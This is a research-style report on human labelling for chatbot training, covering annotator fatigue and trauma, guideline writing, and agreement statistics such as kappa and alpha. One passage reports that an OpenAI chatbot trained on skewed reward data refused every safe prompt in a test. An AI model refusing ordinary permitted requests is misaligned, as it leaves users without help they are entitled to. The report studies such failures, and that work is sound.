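Researchers who want to study drift in safety labels often lack the records they need. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, but the dataset does not show how any annotator's accuracy changed over time, so the researchers had to simulate it. *Who and What?* (2026), which examines why annotators differ on offensive language, leaves out the order of items and gives mood as an example of a factor that may be impossible to measure reliably.

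*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) provides some evidence on the prediction that tired people choose the first response. In a dataset of about 27,700 comparisons, with the responses in random order, humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. People therefore had no overall lean towards either position, but the total might not reveal a lean at the end of the day. If annotators picked the first response 58% of the time in the last of eight hours and 50% of the time before that, the overall figure would be only 51%.

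Inconsistent annotators can change safety labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two human-feedback datasets and found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers attribute the inconsistency mainly to unclear questions and people who have no settled opinion, and their figures do not isolate the effect of fatigue. Habituation could plausibly affect safety labels too, but none of these studies measured how people's harm thresholds change over weeks of disturbing material.

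### The mental health of moderators and safety labellers

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a website's rules, do work similar to that of safety labellers. They often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and may make thousands of decisions in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, summarise earlier research in which moderators reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive memories of what they had seen. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a moderator with PTSD.

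Red-teamers may face an additional strain. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that moderators review harmful material that other people made, while red-teamers have to think up ways to get a model to produce it, document the result and start again.

Two DeepMind studies asked annotators how their work affected their well-being and got very different results. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), contractors judged whether text was toxic, and 62.3% of them said this affected their well-being more than other language tasks did. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that annotators described a worse effect than from similar tasks in only 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%). The researchers found the gap surprising and warned that the two studies used different people and methods. The figures are also hard to compare because the second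 counts surveys rather than people, and anyone who quit because of the material would have stopped filling them in. Annotators in the earlier study could already opt out or mix in other tasks, so those options alone do not explain the difference.

All of this research measures effects on workers rather than the accuracy of their labels. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, for instance, tracked moderators' self-reported well-being for 18 months during a resilience programme. The health risks are reason enough to protect annotators, but they do not show that the labels are wrong, since annotators may apply a harm rule correctly while distressed or carelessly while content.

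### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distress could affect preference labels. They propose that annotators under sustained strain come to favour replies that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, mirror them and postpone practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

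Suppose a user writes that their partner has just left. Reply A tells the user that this is devastating and that everything they feel is justified. Reply B offers a sentence of sympathy, then asks whether they could stay with a friend tonight. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a strained annotator to choose A more often than the same person would when rested and well. They base this on psychological research suggesting that people use their own feelings as information when making judgments and seek comfort when distressed. If many annotators work under the same conditions, averaging their ratings could fail to remove the preference, which could then end up in the model's rewards.

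Distressing material could affect annotators who compare chatbot replies in two ways. They might have labeled descriptions of abuse earlier in the day and still feel the effects, in which case their preferences should depend on which tasks they did before. Or the comparison work might itself include prompts about self-harm and violence, in which case their preferences should shift during a session as such prompts become more frequent. Public sources rarely show whether the same people both label abusive material and compare replies.

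The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

1. The longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating replies.
2. Trained models show the style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose annotators came from different groups and worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
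4. When a user is distressed, affected models offer much more validation relative to advice.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards emotional support over a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about annotators, and testing it requires a company's internal records. Researchers can test the second on public models. Testing the other three requires models whose annotators or working conditions are known to differ, and companies seldom publish such details.

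Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference annotators changed in this way or that any such change reached a model. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They plan a pilot on three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, taken from successive stages of its training. The pilot would test whether their measures can detect the style, but not what causes it.

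A model may seem warm or validating for simpler reasons than annotator distress. The company may have wanted that tone. A voice feature may make the same words feel more personal, or users may read emotion into ordinary text. Hidden instructions and later training can also change a model's tone. Even annotators who are not distressed may favour replies that agree with the user, a known source of flattery in chatbots. The ratings may also not come from people. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3 and could have passed on its own style.

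The second prediction is a weak test of the hypothesis because it could come true even if annotators were not strained. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare the hypothesis with a rival in which ordinary training makes a model about equally warm on every subject, but well-rested annotators would also want more sympathy for a grieving user than for someone asking about train times.

The direction of the effect isn't obvious either. After a day of reading about other people's crises, an annotator might become numb, or impatient with emotional replies. Testing the first prediction would help to settle this. Ideally, the test would assign exposure at random, because annotators with long exposure may also differ in experience and in the tasks they receive.

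### Which protective measures have support

*BanglaMemeX* (2026) had annotators label 3,000 Bangla memes in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. It also set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day, because annotators in a trial phase reported that their attention slipped beyond that number, especially when judging sarcasm and offensiveness. *STEMTOX* (2025) limited annotators to 50 potentially toxic memes a day and added a daily 15-minute well-being session. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on answering hate speech, recommends at most three hours a day on hateful material, regular breaks, and meetings where annotators can raise problems.

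These limits rest mostly on annotators' own reports and common sense, which is enough to justify them as protection for annotators. The exact numbers are guesses if the aim is to improve labels, and they do not transfer well between tasks. An annotator making one comparison a minute would reach a limit of 50 comparisons in under an hour, so a time limit makes more sense for preference work.

Rotating annotators between safety work and other tasks, as DeepMind's contractors had the option to do, reduces each person's exposure to distressing material. But if distress carries over from one task to the next, rotation would also affect ordinary preference labels. A supplier can reduce this risk by scheduling preference work before safety work on the same day, and should record what each annotator did earlier so that a buyer can check for carry-over.

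One annotator in DeepMind's 2022 study pointed out that just being asked to consider a task could be upsetting, even with the option to skip it. Letting people exclude a topic in advance is therefore better than making them open each item and decline it. They should not lose pay for skipping. Opt-outs may also change the labels, because if the people most troubled by threats stop labelling threatening content, those who remain may have a higher threshold for harm. The supplier should count opt-outs by topic.

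Randomising the order of items is the best-supported measure for label quality, and it costs almost nothing. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each annotator, so that errors caused by the order are random rather than shared. The software should also randomise which response comes first. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within the same short period. That might well raise agreement, but annotators working at the same time can also agree because the same conditions impaired their judgement.

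Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions, and Scholer and colleagues suggest inserting duplicates. Repeats let a supplier check whether the other measures are working, though they don't protect anyone on their own.

### Comparing the first hour with the last

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that people took an average of 56 to 57 seconds to judge an item for helpfulness or harmlessness, or about 63 items an hour. Suppose 20 annotators work eight-hour shifts at roughly this speed. Software randomly picks 30 comparisons from each person's first hour, excluding the first 20 or so, when the annotator is still warming up. It repeats them, unmarked, among the last hour's work, with the two responses in the same positions as before. This gives 600 comparisons, each judged twice by the same person, once fresh and once tired.

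Many answers will change even if nobody is tired. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 preference judgements after three days and favoured the same response only 68% of the time. If 32% of the answers change here too, 192 will change. Random changes should go about equally in both directions, so about 96 choices would move to the first response and 96 to the second.

Suppose instead that 112 move to the first response and 80 move to the second. The net shift is 32 out of 600, or 5.3 percentage points. The margin of error uses the same formula as the comparison of two suppliers:

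1.96 × √(192 − 32²/600) / 600 = 0.045

The shift is therefore 5.3 points, plus or minus 4.5, which suggests that people do lean towards the first response late in the day.

This margin assumes all 600 comparisons are independent, but a few very tired people could account for most of the shift. It is safer to calculate each annotator's shift and treat the 20 results as the data. If their standard deviation is 15 points, the margin becomes 2.09 × 15 / √20, or about 7 points, and the team's shift is no longer distinguishable from zero. The supplier should then repeat the test on other days before changing anyone's hours.

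One shift also provides too little data to judge one annotator. Of 30 repeats, about ten answers would change, and at least nine of those changes would have to go in the same direction to be statistically significant. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of irritating phrasing in research papers, had two annotators each relabel 80 hidden repeats. One moved three labels into the "annoying" category and four out of it, while the other moved two in and none out. Neither result was significant, and the second annotator made too few changes for any result to be. However, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, although it was flat within each batch. A supplier should therefore check for jumps between days as well as drift within them.

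For safety labels, the supplier would count changes between "harmful" and "harmless" in each direction. To tell tiredness from habituation, it can have annotators relabel another 30 items from the first hour the next morning. If a shift toward "harmless" has disappeared by then, tiredness probably caused it. If annotators are still more lenient, habituation is a better explanation, although they may also have reinterpreted the guidelines.

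The same test can show whether breaks improve the labels. The supplier would randomly give half its annotators a ten-minute break every hour, leave the rest on the usual schedule and compare the two groups' shifts. With the same standard deviation of 15 points, the supplier would need about 70 annotators in each group to measure the difference to within five points.

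## Writing the guidelines annotators follow

A rested annotator with fair pay and plenty of time can still choose the wrong response if the guidelines are vague or mistaken. Whoever writes the guidelines has to decide how much to leave to the annotator's judgement.

People who write annotation guidelines choose between what legal scholars call rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because it settles in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because someone still has to decide what is excessive on a wet road at night. In preference labelling, "choose the more helpful reply" is a standard, while "mark down any reply that exceeds the word limit in the prompt" is a rule.

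Guidelines can also use a scored rubric. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified example from OpenAI for requests that a chatbot should refuse. A reply with a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help earns 7 points. The annotator deducts a point for each flaw, such as judgemental language, and gives 1 point to any reply with forbidden content.

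Rules take longer to write than standards because the author has to anticipate the cases, but the author does this only once. With a standard, every annotator has to work out how it applies to each item. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar cases, and standards suit rare or varied ones. Chatbot comparisons are frequent but varied, since one prompt may be about tax and the next about a dying relative. Most guidelines therefore mix rules and standards. Rubrics show why a reply lost points, but the total score can be a poor guide to quality, as it was when lawyers scored AI-written answers for JudgmentBench.

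### An experiment on instructions and pay

The best direct evidence comes from Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They recruited 307 people on Prolific and showed each of them the same 100 photographs of building entrances in random order. Participants had to decide whether each entrance was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. Laux and colleagues randomly gave them one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout:

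- **Standard:** a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help.
- **Incomplete rules:** there must be no steps, although a small doorstep or kerb is acceptable if technically necessary. Ramps must be easy to use and safe.
- **Rules:** there must be no steps, although a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm is acceptable. Ramps must be easy to use and safe, and must have a handrail.

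Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base pay if they got eight out of ten randomly chosen answers right.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |
| Rules and bonus | 86.7% (87.5% in the paper's abstract) |

Clear rules raised accuracy by almost 11 points, and the bonus raised it by about two. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the full rules, which makes sense because extra care helps most when people know what to look for. Spending longer on an image was also associated with higher accuracy only among people with the full rules.

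Participants with the full rules took 2.95 seconds per image, compared with 2.56 for those with the standard. They gave about 17.4 correct answers a minute, compared with 17.6 for the other group. A buyer paying by the hour would therefore pay almost the same for each correct label, but the dataset made with the rules would contain about 43% fewer errors. The calculation leaves out the cost of writing the rules, which matters less as the dataset grows.

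The bonus was a much more expensive way to improve accuracy. Laux and colleagues put it at two-thirds of base pay, and people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each image. It may have been even larger relative to base pay, because the paper gives £4.50 as the payment for the whole task, which took about five minutes, but the text shown to participants describes it as an hourly rate. Someone who believed that text would have expected about 35p for the task and a bonus more than eight times as large.

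Participants given rules were also more likely to say the instructions "helped a lot" (56%, compared with 43% of those given the standard and 40% of those given the incomplete rules).

However, one of the researchers decided the correct answers by applying the full rules, so "accuracy" means agreement with those rules. A participant who thought a short, gentle ramp was usable without a handrail was marked wrong, even if a wheelchair user could have gone straight in. Neither the standard nor the incomplete rules mentioned handrails. That may be why these two groups scored so similarly, and why the full rules helped most on entrances that counted as having a barrier (76% correct, against 60% with the standard).

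Laux and colleagues reply that they took the rules from German building codes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. This is a good defence of using rules to judge entrances, but there is no comparable code for what makes a reply to a grieving person helpful. Judging an entrance also takes three seconds and involves a few visible features, while comparing two long replies means weighing accuracy, tone and safety. The result probably transfers to the parts of a comparison that an annotator can check, such as whether a reply kept to the requested length, but it is weak evidence that rules improve the overall choice.

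Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) say in a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance*, that testing the design of instructions is crucial to developing annotation standards. A similar experiment on preference labels would need independent experts to decide which reply is better without seeing any of the competing guidelines.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

OpenAI kept revising the detailed instructions it wrote for the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators at first had to judge whether a reply was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, and instead asked narrower ones, such as whether the reply contained violence or denigrated a protected group.

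OpenAI also had annotators put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. The second ordering reflected what the company really cared about, but using it in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

As an exception, the evaluation guidelines let annotators rate a reply higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Even this careful rule leaves each annotator to decide what "slightly" means.

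Anthropic, by contrast, largely let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant when it collected data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It wanted to test training methods rather than define these words, and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser checks. But about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so one person's habits could have a noticeable effect. Anthropic chose its regular workers for the quality of their writing, not their labels.

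On a sample of about 320 comparisons, these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The difference may not be due to OpenAI's stricter instructions, because the two figures compare different kinds of people judging different material, and OpenAI had screened its annotators for agreement with its researchers.

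Anthropic gave workers few instructions, but those it gave still mattered. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", which Bai and colleagues think explains why the models became somewhat more honest. Yet workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, though they could have checked them with one click. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model and then chose the more harmful of two replies, which steered the conversation towards worse behaviour. Bai and colleagues believe this made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have users mostly choose the better reply.

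DeepMind's guidelines for its Sparrow chatbot fell between these two. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* lists specific rules, such as one against hate and harassment, followed by a catch-all rule against statements that could be considered harmful. DeepMind based several of the helpfulness rules on common failures it saw in an earlier version of the model.

Later in 2022, Anthropic had an AI model make the harm judgements instead of people, using a list of written principles (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Whoever wrote the principles still had to choose between rules and standards. Mu and colleagues object that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI model a lot of discretion, as it would a person.

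### What has become public since

Most of what outsiders know about recent commercial guidelines comes from leaks. The fullest account is Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, based on a 170-page document for suppliers dated 27 January 2025. Annotators first decide whether the user's request is clear and appropriate. They then rate each of two replies on instruction following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction, before comparing the two.

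Many of the instructions are precise. A reply can miss a requested word count by 5% and still count as fully following instructions. Annotators have to open links. This rule would have caught the dead links that Anthropic's workers rewarded. Annotators must also mark down a reply that refers a British user to the US tax authority. When criteria conflict, they must rank truthful and safe replies above misleading or harmful ones, no matter how well written the misleading or harmful ones are.

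The software enforces some of the guidelines. It rejects the top satisfaction rating for a reply that the annotator has marked as less than fully truthful or even slightly harmful. This keeps the ratings consistent, but an annotator who gets an error message can either lower the satisfaction rating or raise the truthfulness rating, and the final record would look equally consistent in both cases.

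Apple's list of harms includes hate speech, encouragement of suicide and false medical claims, but also anything related to Apple's own brand, staff or products. A developer that reused safety labels based on this list without the guidelines might train a model to treat ordinary questions about phones as harmful.

Other leaks are less informative about how annotators make comparisons. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, links to a Reuters report on Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document is more than 200 pages long and defines acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's products. The magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from the supplier Surge AI, last updated in July 2024. According to Futurism, they cover subjects such as medical advice and hate speech. Surge responded that the document was several years old and only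 for internal research, so it may not show what annotators on live projects followed.

Detailed criteria now also guide AI judges. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a rubric for identifying replies that encourage self-harm. A reply counts only if it explicitly encourages the act or gives a concrete method. Sympathy, fiction and referrals to a crisis line do not count. The judge must assess what the reply advocates, not its tone.

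### How guidelines go wrong

Examples help explain a rule, and China's labelling standard requires them in guidelines for functional labels. But annotators may copy features that the author did not mean to teach. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 crowdsourced language datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a set of instructions shared a short phrase pattern that crowd workers could easily notice and follow. Preference annotators mostly choose replies instead of writing them, but the danger is similar. If every good reply in the guidelines is a bulleted list, annotators may start to reward bullets. The author should include some good replies that are short and plain, and some bad ones that are long and tidy.

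Guidelines can also contain conflicting criteria without ranking them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) sorts comparisons between replies into three types, based on which reply each principle in a set favours. In a consensus, the principles favour the same reply. In a conflict, at least two disagree, as when "take an aspirin" is more helpful but "see a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts. In a case of indifference, no principle clearly favours either reply. Annotators have to decide which principle matters more in a conflict, and in a case of indifference they can choose for reasons the guidelines don't mention.

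*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), an analysis that builds on this work, notes that conflict and indifference account for a large portion of the data used to align models. Annotators also disagree in some cases where the principles agree, probably because they misread or ignore them. Ranking the criteria would resolve many conflicts but not indifference. For that, the author of the guidelines has to add a principle, change the pairs of replies or let annotators record a tie.

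Principles can all agree on the wrong response. In an example from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, the principles all favour a reply that gives the number 911 over one that says to call the emergency telephone number. Calling 911 is good advice in the United States, but someone in Berlin should call 112.

Mu and colleagues report a real case of this sort of mistake at OpenAI. In one experiment, annotators ranked replies to users who had written about self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers use this to show what can happen when instructions are underspecified and annotators fall back on their own assumptions. They do not say how many annotators were involved, and the example concerns rankings, not the behaviour of a finished chatbot. Correcting such a problem often means relabelling the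 data or collecting it again.

The 2026 self-harm rubric counts any referral to a crisis line as safe, so it would accept a US hotline number for a user in Kenya. A stricter guideline would prevent this only if it covered location. Apple's rule about the user's country comes closer to solving the problem.

Another omission at OpenAI had a much larger effect. Annotators collected four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. OpenAI asked for a diverse set of replies but did not specify how often a safe prompt should include a refusal as an example of a bad reply. Only a third of the safe prompts had one. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the chatbot trained with it refused every safe prompt in the test, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The annotators had several months' experience,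 and all their ratings could have been correct.

The researchers fixed the dataset by replacing one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt with a refusal. The retrained chatbot still refused about 15% of safe prompts when people evaluated it. A chatbot trained with OpenAI's alternative, rule-based rewards, refused only 3%. In this method, an AI model checks each reply against simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and the results adjust the reward directly. The chatbot trained this way was slightly less safe, giving unsafe replies about 3% of the time, while the one trained on human data gave none.

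Frequent changes cause a different problem, because labels made under different versions may not mean the same thing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Apple's guidelines to September and November 2024, so there were three versions in just over four months. Smaller updates may be much more common. Apple's supplier Transperfect employs about 200 people on this work in Barcelona, and its co-chief executive said the company had received more than 70 updates in a year, or about one every five days.

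That statement was a response to a Politico investigation, which 9to5Mac covered in *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Politico compared documents from before and after March 2025 and found that Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added vaccines, elections and diversity policies to a list of sensitive topics. Transperfect said no update had changed any policy, and Apple said claims that its approach had shifted were completely false. Even if both companies are right about the overall policy, annotators could still have labelled individual replies differently from one month to the next.

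Long guidelines also take time to learn. Reading 170 pages at two minutes a page takes almost six hours. Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), a questionnaire for development teams, asks whether pay covers the time annotators spend reading instructions. If that time is unpaid, annotators paid by the item have good reason to skim the instructions.

Some tasks need knowledge that guidelines cannot supply. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* mentions workers without medical experience who had to review videos of surgery. Vague recruitment makes such mismatches more likely. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report about a technical writer in Texas who accepted a job as a "writing analyst" expecting to write, but the job was to rate and moderate AI-generated text.

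### One medical question, three guidelines

In this invented case, a user taking paracetamol for a sore back asks whether it is safe to add ibuprofen. Response A explains that most adults can take both at the doses on the packet, but people with stomach ulcers or kidney problems should ask a doctor first. Response B says it cannot give medical advice and tells the user to speak to a pharmacist. The case is borderline because A is accurate for most people, but the user has not mentioned their medical history.

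Suppose ten annotators compare the replies under each of three guidelines:

| Guideline | Choose A | Choose B | Pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: choose the more helpful and honest reply | 7 | 3 | 53% |
| Strict, referral: if the question is about taking a medicine, prefer the reply that sends the user to a professional | 1 | 9 | 80% |
| Strict, information: prefer accurate general information with the main warnings, unless the user mentions one of those risks | 9 | 1 | 80% |

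Ten annotators form 45 pairs. If they split 7–3 between labels A and B, 21 pairs agree on A and three agree on B, so 24 of the 45 pairs (53%) agree. If they split 9–1, 36 pairs (80%) agree.

Judged on agreement alone, both strict guidelines would rate far above the loose one, even though they produce opposite labels. Annotators have become better at reproducing the guideline author's view of how a chatbot should handle medicines, but that view may still be wrong. A reward model that fitted the votes exactly, using the Bradley-Terry formula, would score A 0.85 points above B under the loose guideline, 2.2 points below B under the referral rule, and 2.2 points above B under the information rule. A mistaken strict guideline would therefore give the model a stronger training signal than the annotators' own divided opinions.

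The referral rule is easier to apply because annotators can follow it without knowing anything about ibuprofen. Under the information rule, somebody has to check that A's warnings are correct and complete. But a model trained on many labels like those in the second row might send people to a pharmacist with questions that the packet answers.

InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines would not fully settle this case either. Because medical advice is a high-stakes subject, annotators could not prefer A for being much more helpful if it was also slightly riskier. They would still have to decide whether A was riskier at all.

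### Testing and revising a guideline

A good first draft of the guidelines starts with replies the model produces, as DeepMind's helpfulness rules did. It should rank the criteria and tell annotators what to do when none of them applies. The author can then test the draft in a pilot, for example by having ten annotators independently label 100 pairs, deliberately including difficult cases. RWS's *Bias begins at the brief*, a supplier's advice on writing guidelines, also recommends giving annotators a way to log confusing cases throughout the project.

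The next step is to interview annotators about the items on which they split. The interviewer should ask which passage in the guidelines they relied on before revealing what anyone else chose. Different answers call for different remedies:

| What the annotator explains | Remedy |
|---|---|
| "I took 'concise' to mean under 100 words." | Define the word |
| "Nothing in here covers this." | Add a rule, or allow a tie |
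| "I couldn't tell whether the dose was right." | Send such items to a specialist |
| "I understood the rule, but I think it's wrong here." | Reconsider the rule, and keep a record of the objection |

Guideline writers should not add a rule for every disagreement, because some disagreements reflect real differences of opinion. The interviews should also include a few items on which everyone agreed. If ten annotators all chose a US hotline number, for example, that item would never appear on a list of disagreements.

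After revising the guideline, the author should give it a new version number and note what changed and why. The labelling software should store this number with each label so that a buyer who finds a bad rule can tell which labels it affected.

Finally, after a revision, annotators should relabel a fixed set of items that have never been used as examples in the guidelines. Comparing the new labels with the old ones alone would exaggerate the effect of the revision, because people change many of their answers even when the guidelines stay the same. A fairer test is to give the new version to a random half of the annotators and leave the rest with the old one. If 42% of labels change in the first group and 30% in the second, the revision accounts for about 12 percentage points.

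That figure does not show whether the labels improved. Experts who have seen neither version of the guidelines should judge the items on which the majority choice changed. If they mostly prefer the old choices, the supplier should withdraw the revision, even if agreement has gone up. If they mostly prefer the new ones, the supplier can search the older data for prompts that the changed rule covers, such as questions about medicines, and relabel those first.

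## Measuring how consistent the labels are

A developer can check consistency by giving the same items to two annotators, or to one annotator twice, and calculating the share of labels that match. This share is easy to misread.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Suppose two annotators each read 100 chatbot replies and each mark 10 as unsafe, but they have only four of those in common:

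| | B marks unsafe | B marks safe |
|---|---|---|
| A marks unsafe | 4 | 6 |
| A marks safe | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 replies out of 100. But two people who each picked 10 replies at random would agree on about 82, because most replies would get "safe" from both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both annotators would say "unsafe" by chance 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82 and

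κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The annotators' agreement was therefore a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Of the 16 replies that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only four, which matters a lot if the labels will train a safety filter.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the example, Dₒ is 0.12. Of the 200 labels, 20 are "unsafe", so Dₑ is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) = 0.181, and alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it can handle missing labels and any number of annotators, and on a rating scale it can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2.

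| Statistic | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always, next to a chance-corrected figure |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators put the same items into categories |
| Weighted kappa | As above, but the labels have an order, such as −3 to +3 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every item has the same number of labels, perhaps from different people |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Annotators label different, overlapping sets of items, in categories or on a scale |

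Large labelling projects usually fit the last row of the table. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used alpha because its annotators rated overlapping sets of response pairs. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, used weighted kappa because few of its 1,000 annotators shared items, although alpha was designed for that situation.

### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

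Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", terms that come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. The same annotators can score in different bands depending on what they are given to label, which is a reason not to write one of these terms into a supplier's contract.

Two annotators who each catch 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, with independent mistakes, have a kappa of 0.72 if half the replies are unsafe. If only 5% are unsafe, their raw agreement rises from 86% to 90%, but their kappa falls to 0.41. A supplier could therefore raise its annotators' kappa from "moderate" to "substantial" by sending them a batch with more unsafe replies, without making them any more accurate.

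Kappa is not useful when nearly every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two annotators judged whether each of 400 stated preferences was still valid, and both said yes every time. The paper gives no kappa because chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If one annotator had said no once, agreement would have been 99.75% and kappa would have been exactly zero.

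Agreement also depends on the subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that when experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. A buyer who required at least 0.4 would keep the law labels and reject the arts labels, though the arts score may be lower only because people's tastes differ more in the arts.

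Even routine factual annotation can fall below an accepted cut-off for agreement. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), researchers read 41 papers and recorded what each disclosed about its annotators. Their alpha was still only 0.585 after pilot rounds and group discussions.

Finally, a small sample may not show which band of agreement the annotators are in. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts coded the same 60 items for qualities of emotional support. Their kappa for whether a reply endorsed the user's view was 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, which spans almost no agreement beyond chance to "substantial" agreement.

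### Published levels of agreement

Many language-technology papers don't report agreement values, especially papers that evaluate models. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found this gap, among others, when they used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025.

The table gives some public examples. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) is about dialogue with people who have dementia. Dsouza and Kovatchev relabelled part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset for *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025).

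| Data | Task | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older datasets** | | | |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Better reply | Screened contractors, with one another | 73% raw |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Better reply | Crowd workers, with researchers | 63% raw |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Safe or unsafe | Full-time annotators | 82% raw |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | More helpful reply | Full-time annotators | 62% raw |
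| *HelpSteer2*, 2024 | Helpfulness score | Up to five per item | Weighted κ 0.47, then 0.71 after selection and review |
| **2025–2026** | | | |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Better reply, or neither | Two graduate students per item | 59% raw, weighted κ 0.40 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Preference from −3 to +3 | Three to five per item, closest three kept | Weighted κ 0.89 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Better research report | Three experts per item | 71% raw, Fleiss' κ 0.43 |
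| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Better reply in dementia care | Three per item, including care experts | Fleiss' κ 0.52, α 0.59 |
| JudgmentBench (Yang and colleagues) | Better legal answer | Lawyers, with the consensus of other lawyers | 66% raw |
| German TikTok study, 2026 | Hate speech | Crowd workers, with one another | κ 0.47 |

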